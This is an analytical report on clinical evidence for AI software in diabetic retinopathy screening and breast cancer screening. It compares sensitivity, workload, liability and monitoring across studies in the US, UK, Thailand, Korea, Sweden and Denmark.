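The RAIDERS trial in Rwanda made a fairer comparison because it randomised only patients with a positive AI result. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* (2025) reports that among patients who heard the result immediately, 51.5% went for specialist care, compared with 39.6% of those who waited for a human grader. The difference was only just statistically significant. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* (2025) reports that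 in an American cohort that used IDx-DR to assist human graders, 35.5% attended follow-up within three months, against 12% in the comparison group.

The software's benefit depends on how many patients follow up, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that 1,000 people have more than mild retinopathy and half of them attend a specialist examination with 73% sensitivity. The specialists find 365 cases. If the software tests all 1,000 people instead, it finds about 872. About 558 of them reach a specialist at ACCESS's follow-up rate of 64%, but only about 310 do at the American cohort's rate of 35.5%. On these assumptions, replacing specialist examinations with software leads to more cases being seen and identified only if at least 42% of patients with true positive results follow up. If the software tests only people who would otherwise have had no examination, every patient with a true positive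 result who follows up is a gain.

### Who is liable for a missed case

Abràmoff argues that the maker of an autonomous system should be liable for harm if the doctor used it properly and for its authorised purpose. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms* explains that he would leave the doctor responsible for proper use. The doctor would also remain liable for assistive AI, whose output a clinician can judge independently. This division makes sense in primary care, where doctors use the test because they cannot interpret a retina themselves.

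The American Medical Association also recommends that developers of autonomous AI accept liability and carry insurance, according to *Current status and practical considerations of artificial intelligence use*. Digital Diagnostics welcomed the policy in *The AMA paves the way for AI innovation with new policy recommendations*. The company already accepts liability in its contracts, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* (2026) calls exceptional.

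A contract between a company and a clinic does not determine whom an injured patient can sue. The Milbank Memorial Fund points to several lines of American cases suggesting that doctors bear the burden of errors in AI output. AJMC (2026) reports that no federal statute assigns shared responsibility to an AI system, and Stanford HAI's *Liability Risk Healthcare AI* (2024) describes the case law as sparse.

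Saenz, Harned, Abràmoff and colleagues (2023) are more optimistic about the doctor's position in *Autonomous AI systems in the face of liability, regulations and costs*. They expect courts to favour doctors who follow a rigorously validated system, and note that people acting as jurors in experiments often declined to blame a doctor for following an AI system's bad advice. They also concede that only real lawsuits will settle the matter, and that makers may negotiate a cap on what they owe a hospital. The value of a company's promise to accept liability therefore depends on the terms of its contract.

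A patient whose retinopathy was missed might have trouble suing the maker, even one willing to accept liability. The FDA authorised IDx-DR knowing that it missed about 13% of cases in its trial, so a single miss may not show that the product was defective or the company negligent.

### Rivals and uptake

FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for IDx-DR* created a new category, retinal diagnostic software, and other companies soon entered it. On 3 August 2020, the agency cleared Eyenuk's EyeArt, which reports both more than mild retinopathy and vision-threatening retinopathy. *Artificial Intelligence in Predicting Systemic Complications From Retinal Findings* (2026) gives EyeArt's sensitivity for more than mild disease as about 96% and its specificity as 88%, from a trial of 942 patients.

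According to Innolitics, AEYE Health's AEYE-DS received its first clearance on 10 November 2022. It needs only one picture per eye, and a later clearance covers a handheld camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitivities of 92% to 93% and specificities of 89% to 94% in three studies. The system detected everyone at level 43 or higher, as IDx-DR had.

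Most of these researchers work for AEYE Health, and they present their results as an improvement on IDx-DR. In their main study, their system detected 53 of 57 cases, a sensitivity of 93% with a confidence interval of 83% to 97%. That interval overlaps widely with the one for IDx-DR, and the two trials tested different patients, so the comparison does not show which system is more sensitive.

The camera also affects accuracy. Digital Diagnostics developed LumineticsGo, a handheld version of its system that takes one picture per eye. According to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (2024), those pictures have less contrast and cover less of the retina than the original system's. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues quote LumineticsGo's sensitivity as 81%, and 76.6% for vision-threatening disease. This supports the FDA's decision to authorise software together with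 a particular camera.

American health care made it easy to pay for these tests. *A reimbursement framework for artificial intelligence in healthcare* reports that the American Diabetes Association accepted autonomous AI examinations in its 2020 standards of care, and a national quality measure for health plans now counts them. A billing code for autonomous retinal screening followed in 2021.

Few people with diabetes have had AI-based retinal screening. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* (2025) cites an analysis that found fewer than 5% had it between 2019 and 2023. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues estimate that IDx-DR and EyeArt together account for less than 0.1% of American screenings. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of patients and the second is a share of screenings. Dvey-Aharon's company, AEYE Health, also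 has a commercial reason to prefer the lower figure. Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system, but that number doesn't show how often they use it.

Dvey-Aharon and colleagues attribute the low use of the older systems to their practical demands. They say that photography can take up to 30 minutes, about a quarter of patients need eye drops, and a desktop camera takes up space. These criticisms come from a competitor, but the figure for drops matches the one in IDx-DR's own trial. Because the software is so little used, it has not yet closed the gap in American eye screening or replaced many specialist examinations.

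### Accuracy in routine clinics

Recent studies of other products suggest that accuracy can change outside a pivotal trial. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings* (2025) reports that one system in Indian public clinics had a sensitivity of 78.9% for referable retinopathy but only 26.5% for macular oedema. IDx-DR uses different software and cameras, so these figures do not apply to it directly, but the result for oedema fits the known difficulty of finding it in flat photographs.

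Image quality can also suffer. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025) examined photographs of 4,537 patients from 45 sites that used Google's ARDA system. The software could not grade retinopathy in 20.9% of them, and human graders could not in 13.1%. IDx-DR failed to give a result for only about 4% of people in its trial. A clinic with a failure rate like ARDA's would have to send many more patients to a specialist because their photographs were poor.

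*AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (2026) reported a better result for another algorithm, DAIRET. Among 1,051 patients in routine diabetes care, DAIRET missed none of the 25 referable cases. All 25 were moderate, so the study doesn't show how well DAIRET detects more severe disease, and the lower confidence limit for sensitivity was 86.3%.

Another 15 patients whom DAIRET had cleared lacked a complete reference examination. Sensitivity would fall to 89.3% if three of them had referable disease, and to 62.5% if all 15 did. The researchers could calculate this range because they had tried to check every negative result, whereas an American clinic that follows IDx-DR's instructions does not.

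## National retinal screening programmes that replaced human graders

IDx-DR mostly reaches Americans who might otherwise have no eye examination. Britain's national programmes already invite everyone with diabetes aged 12 or over, and trained graders read the photographs. Software there takes over the graders' work, so its benefit has to come from saved labour or better detection.

Scotland replaced human graders with software in 2011. England has tested several products on a large scale but still relies on human graders. In Thailand, Google's software has been used in the national programme, with specialists reading the same images afterwards.

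### Scotland's automated grader

Scotland's diabetic retinopathy screening programme began in 2003 and uses cameras that usually work without eye drops (Zachariah, Wykes and Yorston, 2015, *The Scottish Diabetic Retinopathy Screening programme*). Its automated grader, iGradingM, only separates patients whose photographs are gradable and show no retinopathy from those who need manual grading, according to *Deep learning detection of diabetic retinopathy in Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme*. The first group returns to routine screening. Human graders review the photographs of everyone else, including those with poor images, and decide how severe any disease is and whether to refer the patient.

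The software checks image quality and looks for microaneurysms, which are often the earliest visible sign of retinopathy. Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues (2025), in *Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening*, call it rules-based, meaning that people wrote its rules by hand. The Scottish paper describes it as a support vector machine, a method that learns from examples how to separate two groups. Both descriptions could be right if engineers chose the features and a trained classifier combined them.

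Before the national launch, researchers in Grampian, in north-east Scotland, compared the software with first-level human graders on 14,406 photographs of 6,722 consecutive patients.

| Result in the Grampian study | Human graders | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with any retinopathy or ungradable images whom the grader flagged | 86.5% | 90.5% |
| Patients needing referral or an early recheck whom the grader flagged | 99.1% | 97.9% |
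| Patients with clear, healthy images whom the grader cleared | 95.3% | 67.4% |

The software flagged more disease overall than the human graders did because it flagged far more people. It missed 2.1% of patients with more serious disease, while the human graders missed 0.9%. Scotland accepted this small loss in detection in exchange for less manual grading. Based on these figures, the software would have cleared about 46% of all patients.

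*Assessment of Automated Disease Detection in Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Using Two-Field Photography* (Goatman, Charnley and colleagues, 2011) tested related software on 8,271 screening episodes in South London. The software detected 98.3% to 99.3% of referable episodes, depending on its settings, and all 192 episodes with moderate-to-severe or proliferative retinopathy. It would have cut manual grading by 26% to 38%.

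In a later and larger London study, iGradingM labelled every episode as either diseased or ungradable. This failure was safe, because human graders would still have read every episode, but the software would have saved no work. The fault was also easy to notice, whereas one that made the software clear too many patients would be much harder to spot, because nobody looks at the images it clears unless the programme samples them.

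Scotland still uses an automated grader, as The Ophthalmologist's *Keeping an eye on diabetes* noted in April 2026. Researchers have since trained a deep-learning alternative on national data from 179,944 patients, but had quality-assurance grades for only 744 images. Years of routine use are reassuring about average results, but few rare misses will be found without independent checks of more images than this.

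### EyeArt on 30,000 English screening episodes

English graders read more than 12 million retinal photographs a year. A study published in 2021 tested version 2.1 of EyeArt, an American system the FDA cleared in 2020, on 30,405 consecutive screening episodes from three English programmes. EyeArt flagged 95.7% of the episodes that human graders had called referable or ungradable, including every case of moderate-to-severe or proliferative retinopathy. It also correctly classified just over half of the episodes without referable disease, enough to halve the graders' workload.

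The lower confidence limit for the software's sensitivity to proliferative disease was 97.9%, so it could still have been missing about one such case in 50, and a larger study was needed to find out.

### Eight products on the same London images

Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues (2025), in *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy*, ran eight commercial products on all the images the North East London programme took in 2021 and 2022. They analysed 201,438 screening episodes from 126,365 people. No company had trained its software on these images, and none could see the human grades.

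The table shows each product's sensitivity for all referable disease and for proliferative retinopathy. The last two columns show how many disease-free episodes each product flagged and how much of the workload would remain for human graders.

| Product | Referable disease detected | Proliferative disease detected | Disease-free episodes flagged | All episodes left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
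| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% | 73.5% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% | 48.5% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% | 64.9% |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% | 34.1% |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% | 28.3% |
| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% | 22.8% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% | 32.7% |

NEC's software found the most disease but would have left human graders with nearly three-quarters of the work. MONA's saved the most work but missed about one referable episode in six. The operating points the companies chose explain only part of this difference, since EyeArt detected more referable disease than DRISTi while flagging fewer healthy people.

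Most of the variation in sensitivity came from early retinopathy with signs of damage near the centre of the retina (maculopathy), which made up 76% of referable episodes. Sensitivity ranged from 79.5% to 98.3% for this group, compared with 96.7% to 99.8% for moderate-to-severe retinopathy. Human graders also disagree more often about the milder cases.

Many of the missed patients did not need urgent treatment. Among 18,887 episodes with referable disease and good eyesight, each product cleared between 5 and 24 that had led to an urgent hospital referral for retinopathy. It cleared another 6 to 56 that had led to other hospital referrals for the disease. Most of the remaining patients had repeat imaging within six months. As a safeguard, the researchers also tested sending everyone with poor eyesight to a human grader, whatever the software's result. This raised detection of referable disease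 to between 87% and 99%.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight products did at least as well as primary graders on the more severe disease, but this depends on how the graders' performance is measured. Primary graders called 95.8% of proliferative episodes referable, and all eight products matched or exceeded that rate. However, the graders saw at least some retinopathy in 98.4% of these episodes, which in England is enough to send the images to a second person. Only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded 98.4%.

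The comparison also favours the human graders. The researchers treated the final human grade as correct, and for 90% of the episodes that the primary grader cleared, the primary grader's was the only grade. If that grader missed disease, the researchers counted a false positive when the software found it and a correct negative when the software missed it too.

### Differences between ethnic groups and ages

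Earlier software often came from studies of mostly White populations, and retinal pigment affects how a photograph looks. Rudnicka and colleagues therefore chose a programme that serves large White, Black and South Asian populations. They needed about 200,000 episodes to compare sensitivity for proliferative disease precisely enough between these groups.

For moderate-to-severe and proliferative disease, each product's sensitivity usually varied by less than two percentage points between groups. The gaps were larger when early disease with maculopathy was included. DRISTi detected 91.0% of referable episodes in White patients and 83.9% in Black patients, while EyeArt detected 97.8% and 98.5%, respectively. However, EyeArt also flagged 48.1% of Black patients without referable disease, compared with 35.8% of White patients.

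Age made more difference for some products. MONA detected 90.2% of referable disease in people under 30 but only 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils often spoil photographs of older eyes, and human graders also missed active proliferative disease more often in older patients.

These results cover only the companies that agreed to take part. The researchers invited 25, but Google, Digital Diagnostics, the Korean company VUNO and the supplier of Scotland's grader did not join. Some companies may have stayed out for fear of poor results. *Comparing AI Models for Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, from the International Centre for Eye Health, describes another independent comparison, which tested four products. Three found all 93 proliferative cases and the fourth, SELENA+, missed one.

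### What England would remove, and its present policy

In the design Macdonald and colleagues describe, software would replace the primary grader. A secondary grader would read everything the software flagged and 10% of what it cleared. The other 90% of cleared patients would go straight back to routine screening without anyone having looked at their images. At present, one person looks at them.

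The 10% sample is the same size as the existing check on human graders, and is good for estimating an overall error rate but poor for finding rare, serious misses. In the London data, EyeArt cleared about 104,000 episodes, of which about 12 had proliferative disease. Graders who read a random tenth of them would expect to find about one of the 12. The published results give only counts of positives and negatives, so they do not show whether the scores for those 12 were close to the operating point or far from it.

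Macdonald and colleagues suggest that human graders initially read more than 10% of the images the software clears, and that programmes analyse the types of error as well as the number. They also want studies to measure the whole pathway, because secondary graders may behave differently if they know the software has flagged an image. English secondary graders work without seeing the primary grader's decision, and a programme could also hide the software's result from them.

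They are less concerned that software will overlook other eye diseases. The programme's stated purpose is to find diabetic eye disease, and it tells patients to have routine eye checks as well.

Lower cost is the main attraction. Rudnicka and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that triage by software could save the NHS £8 million to £10 million a year on screening about 2 million people, or £4 to £5 per person. That estimate is based on older software and needs updating. The saving also depends on the false positive rate, since a product that flags most healthy people adds a software fee without removing much human work.

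England does not yet use automated grading. The UK National Screening Committee concluded in 2021 that more research was needed first (*Automated grading in diabetic eye screening*). It consulted on new evidence from May to 3 August 2026, and OT's *UK National Screening Committee consults on use of AI* (2026) reported that its advice against automated grading still stood. The committee will consider the responses before it updates its recommendation (UK National Screening Committee, *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence*, 2026).

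### Google's software in Thai clinics

The London researchers tested software on stored photographs, so no patient's care depended on it. Patients' care did depend on Google's software in a Thai study that Paisan Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues reported in 2022. The study covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites, where the software gave a result while the patient was still in the clinic. Regional retina specialists later read every image as a safety check.

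The software detected 91.4% of vision-threatening retinopathy and the regional specialists who checked it detected 84.8%, as judged by a separate panel of specialists. Specificity was about 95% for both. The software was therefore at least as accurate as the regional specialists. Because the study removed no human reading, it could not show what would happen to patients whom the software wrongly cleared if nobody looked at their images afterwards.

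Emma Beede and colleagues at Google watched nurses use the software in 11 Thai clinics and published their findings in 2020. In the first six months, it rejected 21% of 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Only two of the clinics had a dedicated room that staff could darken, and in bright light patients' pupils are too small for a good photograph. Slow internet connections caused delays.

The nurses sometimes thought they could read an image that the software had rejected, but they could not overrule the software. The study's rules required them to refer the patient to an ophthalmologist, which could mean a long and unnecessary trip. Google later changed the rules so that a specialist reviewed rejected images after the visit, before any referral, but the nurses still could not overrule the software themselves.

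### Seoul: one specialist and software against two specialists

In the Scottish and proposed English designs, software can clear a patient without anyone reading the images. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* (Baek, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested a more cautious design in which one person still reads every image. Two of the four authors work for VUNO, which makes the software they tested.

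One study used 6,904 photographs from Seoul National University Hospital, which three retina specialists had each read independently. It compared two methods of double reading. In human–human reading, two specialists were the readers and the third was the arbitrator. In AI–human reading, the software replaced one of the first two. The study reconstructed both methods from the recorded labels, so no specialist saw the software's result.

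AI–human reading needed 1.02 human readings per image for diabetic retinopathy, compared with just over 2 for human–human reading. The three AI–human combinations, which differed in which specialists took part, had sensitivities of 95.9% to 96.8%, against 97.4% for human–human reading. They missed 3 to 8 more of the 538 diseased images than the human readers did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Baek and colleagues found the combinations non-inferior with a margin of five percentage points, which would allow about 27 extra misses, but they chose that margin after the fact.

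Arbitration corrected the software's false alarms much better than its misses. Human readers overturned 90% to 97% of the false alarms for diabetic retinopathy, but recovered only 17 to 20 of the 37 diseased images that the software had missed. A missed image was recovered only if the first specialist flagged it and the arbitrator agreed. At their overall rates of flagging the disease, both would have flagged roughly 30 to 35 of the 37 if their errors were independent of the software's. The software and the specialists therefore tended to miss the same images, which makes the software less useful as a second reader.

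VUNO had set the software's operating point for 99% sensitivity on other data, but in this study the software alone reached only 93.1%. A hospital relying on the 99% figure would have expected about 5 misses among these images instead of 37.

Results differed for the other two diseases. For blocked retinal veins, AI–human reading performed about as well as human–human reading. For age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina, human–human reading had a sensitivity of 84.5%, while the AI–human combinations ranged from 84.2% to 95.0%. The specialists varied widely in how readily they diagnosed this disease, and those more reluctant to diagnose it overruled many of the software's correct flags. The study's reference labels also started from the same specialists' readings, which may have favoured the human–human method.

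### Why a later screen can make up for a miss

The main reason to accept a higher miss rate in retinal screening than in breast screening is that diabetic retinopathy usually takes years to threaten sight, so the next year's screen may catch a missed case in time to treat it. Women in England wait three years between mammograms, and a missed cancer may spread before the next one.

Repeat screening can catch disease that an earlier screen missed, but the same software may make the same mistake again. Suppose each screen misses 15% of people with early disease. If the errors are independent from year to year, the share missed n times in a row is 0.15ⁿ, or 2.3% after two screens and 0.3% after three. If instead half of the people missed at the first screen have features the software will never recognise, and its errors for everyone else are independent from year to year, 8.1% are still undetected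 after two screens and 7.5% after three.

However, the disease changes over time, and this matters more than repeating the test. In the London study, Retmarker detected 79.5% of early retinopathy with maculopathy but 96.7% of moderate-to-severe retinopathy. A patient it misses at the earlier stage therefore has a good chance of being found if the disease gets worse, even if the software would have repeated its mistake on an unchanged eye.

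This argument does not hold for proliferative disease. The new vessels can bleed or pull the retina away from the back of the eye before the next appointment, so English programmes refer active cases urgently. Each of the eight products missed between about 10 and 83 of the 1,978 proliferative episodes in London. Detection was worse without maculopathy, falling to 92.5% for OphtAI. Someone attending for the first time may already have disease this advanced.

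The argument also depends on patients coming back on time. *Action on diabetic macular oedema* calls for better ways to reach people with a poor attendance record. If the software misses disease in someone who attends every other yearly appointment, their next screening is two years later. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend specialist follow-up. That helps patients the software flags, but not those it wrongly clears, who have no reason to return early.

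Programmes have also lengthened the screening interval for people at low risk. Since October 2023, English patients with two clear screens in a row can wait two years for the next one. If software wrongly clears someone twice, those mistakes help to qualify them for the longer wait. Olvera-Barrios, Owen and colleagues (2023) found in *Ethnic disparities in progression rates for sight-threatening diabetic retinopathy* that the disease progresses at different rates in different ethnic groups. Software with equal sensitivity in every group could therefore still do more harm in those where the disease advances faster.

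## ScreenTrustCAD: one of two radiologists replaced in Stockholm

Researchers in the Seoul study combined recorded readings to estimate the effect of replacing one of two specialists with software. *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023) tested that replacement prospectively in breast screening. The study, called ScreenTrustCAD, covered 55,581 women aged 40 to 74 at Capio S:t Göran Hospital in Stockholm from April 2021 to June 2022. The hospital has since replaced one of its two radiologists with the trial software in ordinary screening.

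### Three independent readers

Two radiologists and Insight MMG, software from the Korean company Lunit, assessed nearly every mammogram. The other 124 examinations (0.2%) had no second radiologist's reading, so the researchers used the software's result in its place. Neither radiologist saw the other's decision or the software's result. If any of the three flagged the mammogram, two radiologists discussed it and decided whether to recall the woman. During this consensus discussion, they could see the software's score and the areas it had outlined.

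The hospital recorded who had flagged each mammogram, so the researchers could count afterwards how many cancers and recalls each combination of readers would have produced. For example, a cancer that only the second radiologist had flagged counted for two radiologists but not for one radiologist plus AI, which always used the first radiologist's decision. All the combinations applied to the same women, so differences between groups of women can't explain the results. The study was also more realistic than running software on old images, because radiologists discussed the software's flags and the women they recalled had further tests.

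The researchers chose Insight MMG because it had performed best of three commercial products in an earlier comparison by some of them. They used 6,625 older examinations from two Stockholm hospitals to set its threshold at the score where the software and one radiologist found 2% more cancers than two radiologists did. Those examinations were done on the same make of mammography machine as the trial used. The study left out 2,763 women with breast implants because nobody had validated the software for them. Lunit reimbursed the hospital's costs, and the senior author, Fredrik Strand, had received speaker fees from the company, but the funders had no role in the design or analysis.

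### Cancers, recalls and consensus discussions

| Readers | Sent to consensus | Recalled | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 4,104 (7.4%) | 1,629 (2.9%) | 250 |
| One radiologist plus AI | 4,972 (8.9%) | 1,556 (2.8%) | 261 |
| AI alone | 3,162 (5.7%) | 861 (1.5%) | 246 |
| Two radiologists plus AI | 6,002 (10.8%) | 1,716 (3.1%) | 269 |

Before the study began, the researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 15%. One radiologist plus AI would pass if the researchers could rule out a loss of more than 15% of the cancers that two radiologists found, or about 37 of the 250. They based this margin on earlier Swedish research, in which the least sensitive quarter of radiologists had 15% lower sensitivity than the most sensitive quarter. The margin was generous, since a real loss of several per cent could have passed. One radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists,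 with a 95% confidence interval from no change to 9% more.

The software flagged 19 cancers that both radiologists had cleared, and it marked the right place in all 19. One radiologist plus AI would have missed 8 cancers that only the second radiologist had flagged, leaving a net gain of 11. That is one cancer gained for about every 2,900 women screened and one lost for about every 7,000. Dembrower and colleagues describe the combination as statistically superior to two radiologists, but this claim depends on only 27 cancers. A simple exact test on the 19-to-8 split gives a p-value of about 0.05, so the superiority claim is much less secure than the claim of non-inferiority.

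A later prospective study, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, showed a similar trade-off. Two radiologists found 105 cancers and the software found 10 more. If the software had replaced one of the radiologists, the programme would have gained those 10 and missed 4 or 5 of the 105.

The net gain of 11 cancers in Stockholm consisted of 5 invasive cancers and 6 cases of ductal carcinoma in situ. The number of invasive cancers that were larger than 2 cm or had spread to lymph nodes rose from 77 to 81. The gain therefore extended beyond the earliest and least dangerous disease, but these numbers are too small to show whether the software increased overdiagnosis.

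One radiologist plus AI sent 21% more mammograms to consensus discussion than two radiologists did, but 4% fewer women were recalled. The discussion dismissed most of the software's extra flags. If either reader's flag had led straight to recall, as it does in some programmes, 4,972 women would have been recalled instead of 1,556.

AI alone missed 23 cancers that at least one radiologist had flagged and found the same 19 extra ones, for a total of 246. The confidence interval ran from 7% fewer cancers than two radiologists found to 4% more, so AI alone met the same margin. It also cut recalls by 47%. Radiologists would still have discussed the mammograms that the software flagged, but nobody would have looked at the other 94%. Dembrower and colleagues say AI-only reading would first have to take account of earlier mammograms and symptoms such as a lump.

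ScreenTrustCAD's results are better than those of most similar studies. Sossavi and colleagues pooled studies in which software replaces one reader and found that detection was 2% lower and recalls were 12% higher than with double reading, though chance could explain either difference. ScreenTrustCAD was the only prospective study they pooled. *AI for mammography screening* (2023), a commentary published with the Stockholm results, argues that filling in arbitration results from old decisions, as several of the other studies did, probably understates what the software can add.

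### What the trial could not measure

In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read every mammogram, apart from the 124 examinations without a second reading, and each could expect a colleague to read it too. The trial therefore did not test a service with one radiologist and the software, and could not show how a radiologist behaves as the only human reader.

The consensus discussions also differed from those in a programme with one radiologist, because when only the software had flagged a mammogram, the panel knew that two colleagues had seen nothing suspicious. Dembrower and colleagues think this made panels more likely to dismiss the software's flags, which would make its results look worse than they should. If only one colleague had read the mammogram as negative, a panel might recall more women and find more cancers among them. The low recall figure for AI alone is even less certain, since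 in practice a panel would have no earlier human readings to consult.

The trial also could not compare interval cancers, because almost every woman had all three readings and there was no separate group screened without the second radiologist. If the hospital had been using one radiologist plus AI, the 8 cancers that only the second radiologist flagged might have appeared later as interval cancers. In the trial, doctors found and treated them. Measuring how removing a radiologist affects interval cancers requires randomising women to separate groups, as the Swedish MASAI trial did.

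The trial could not measure the sensitivity of any combination of readers because the 49,579 women whom no reader flagged had no further tests. The researchers planned a 23-month follow-up to estimate how many of these women had cancer, and to find interval cancers that a reader had flagged but the consensus panel had dismissed.

In ScreenTrustCAD, the first radiologist flagged 15 of the 23 cancers that the software missed, which supports keeping one human reader. Only the second radiologist flagged the other 8. The paper's main results don't give the software's scores for any of the 23, so they don't show whether it narrowly missed these cancers or rated them as clearly normal. Even with scores, 8 cases at one hospital would be too few to estimate how often the software and a radiologist would both miss an obvious cancer.

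*Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial* (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2025), a later analysis of 54,991 of the women, found that panels recalled 4.6% of those flagged only by the software, compared with 14.2% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Yet among the women recalled, 22% of those flagged only by the software had cancer, against 3.4% of those flagged only by one radiologist. Panels may have been too sceptical of the software and dismissed some cancers it had found.

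The same figures could also mean that the signs in those mammograms were harder for a person to see, as the researchers acknowledge in AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists trust mammography AI software?* Analyzing the interval cancers among the roughly 1,800 women flagged only by the software and then cleared by the panels would help settle the question, but the researchers had not yet done this in March 2025.

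### Routine use since June 2023

Capio S:t Göran began using the software in place of one radiologist in June 2023. Its radiologists had been working evenings and weekends to clear a backlog, according to *One AI, one radiologist* (Nicholls, January 2026), an account of a talk by Karin Dembrower, its head of breast radiology. The hospital invites about 80,000 women a year, and 75% to 80% of them attend.

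One radiologist reads each mammogram without access to the software's result, and flagged examinations go to a consensus discussion. The software cannot recall a woman by itself. Karolinska Institutet (2023) quotes a researcher from the study as saying that a radiologist must make the judgement before any recall. He also advised hospitals to choose software tested on images from the type of machine they use, and to monitor it continuously after introducing it.

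The software needs monitoring because the effect of its operating point can drift from what was intended. In the trial, a setting meant to raise detection by 2% raised it by more. Dembrower and colleagues warned in 2023 that hospitals had no quality-assurance protocols for detecting and correcting such shifts. Before putting the software into routine use, the hospital worked with the authorities and its suppliers on secure computer systems and a legal framework that covers the software's mistakes.

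Dembrower presented early results at a radiology conference in December 2024. According to AuntMinnie's *AI successful in replacing radiologist in double-reading settings* (2024), the share of mammograms flagged rose from 7.4% to 8.7% after the change, while recalls fell from 2.8% to 2.5%. Patients' wait, previously five to six weeks, disappeared.

The effect on cancer detection is much less clear. The report gives an increase from 4.8 to 5.5 cancers per 1,000 women, but it also lists 93 cancers among 16,217 women before the change and 154 among 26,629 after it. Those counts give nearly equal rates of 5.7 and 5.8 per 1,000. With so few cancers, even a rise from 4.8 to 5.5 could be due to chance.

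Lunit advertises a 15% increase in detection and an 11% fall in recalls after one year, which matches the rates printed in 2024, but Nicholls reports a 12.2% increase in detection and a 26% fall in recalls. All these figures come from conference talks, and they compare one period with another rather than two groups of women screened at the same time. The women screened while the hospital was clearing its backlog may have differed from those screened later. The fall in recalls appears in every account, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

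In December 2024, Dembrower expected to have results on interval cancers by June 2025, but Nicholls' account of Dembrower's talk in September 2025 doesn't include any. At the same session, Pascal Baltzer of Vienna General Hospital said the evidence on interval cancers and overdiagnosis was still short-term, and interval-cancer data were the next step.

The hospital must now rely mainly on interval cancers to learn what it lost by replacing the second radiologist. If the trial's rates still hold, about 21 of the 62,000 or so women screened each year would have cancers that only the software flags, and about 9 would have cancers that only a second radiologist would have flagged. The hospital can count the 21 as it finds them but not the 9, because no second radiologist reads those mammograms any more. Having one read a random tenth of the mammograms would find about one such cancer a year.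 Dembrower's department is nevertheless turning its attention to AI-only reading.

### Replacing the stronger or the weaker reader

In ScreenTrustCAD it probably made little difference which radiologist the software replaced. Each radiologist took the next unread examination, so the first and second readers came from the same pool of 11, who had a median of 17 years' experience. Some other programmes give the second reading to their more experienced staff.

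In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, Elhakim, Stougaard and colleagues (2024) simulated replacing either the first or the second reader with a slightly newer version of Insight MMG. They used 249,402 mammograms from 2014 to 2018 from the Region of Southern Denmark, each read by two radiologists who did not see each other's decisions. Follow-up to the next screen, or for up to 24 months, identified 2,033 cancers, including 558 interval cancers. The second readers were more experienced than the first and more accurate on every measure.

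| Result compared with two radiologists | AI replaces first reader | AI replaces second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 (6.03 with two radiologists) | 6.09 | 5.91 |
| Sensitivity | No significant change | 1.58 percentage points lower |
| Share of mammograms sent to arbitration | 0.99 percentage points higher | 1.22 percentage points higher |
| Human readings | 48.8% fewer | 48.7% fewer |

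Replacing the second reader instead of the first meant finding about 30 fewer cancers across the whole set of mammograms, for the same reduction in readings. The software and its operating point were identical in both cases, so the difference came from the radiologist who remained. A programme that checks only whether software is as good as an average reader could miss this loss.

Whether the software replaced the first or the second reader, it caught some of the interval cancers that both radiologists had missed, but the software and the remaining radiologist together found fewer of the cancers that double reading had detected. The gains made up for the losses only when the software replaced the first reader. Elhakim and colleagues note that many earlier simulations had not reported which reader the software replaced or how experienced that reader was.

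The Danish study was a simulation, so its estimates are less certain than they look. Where the software disagreed with the remaining radiologist and the records held no arbitration, the researchers simulated a decision with the same accuracy as the original arbitrators'. They also chose the score above which the software flagged a mammogram using the same mammograms they tested it on, which can make the software look more accurate than it is. This threshold was about 81 out of 100, far above the 53.4 used in Stockholm. It made the software about as specific as the average first reader, whereas the Stockholm threshold flagged more women and left the consensus panel to decide which of them to recall. This could be one reason why a radiologist plus the software found more cancers than two radiologists in Stockholm but at best matched them in Denmark.

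The Danish comparison also assumes that the readers' roles stay the same, but a programme can reassign its staff once software does half the readings. If it removes the less experienced first readers, it keeps the stronger readers but gives junior radiologists less practice. If it shares the remaining readings among everyone, some women's mammograms will be read only by a junior radiologist and the software. Elhakim and colleagues recommend considering how performance varies between readers before choosing a design.

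### Readings saved and hours saved

Replacing one of two readers halves the number of first-round readings. This reduces breast radiologists' total workload by less than half, although it is often presented as halving it. Reading is quick, and radiologists also discuss disagreements, assess women who have been called back, carry out biopsies and see patients with symptoms.

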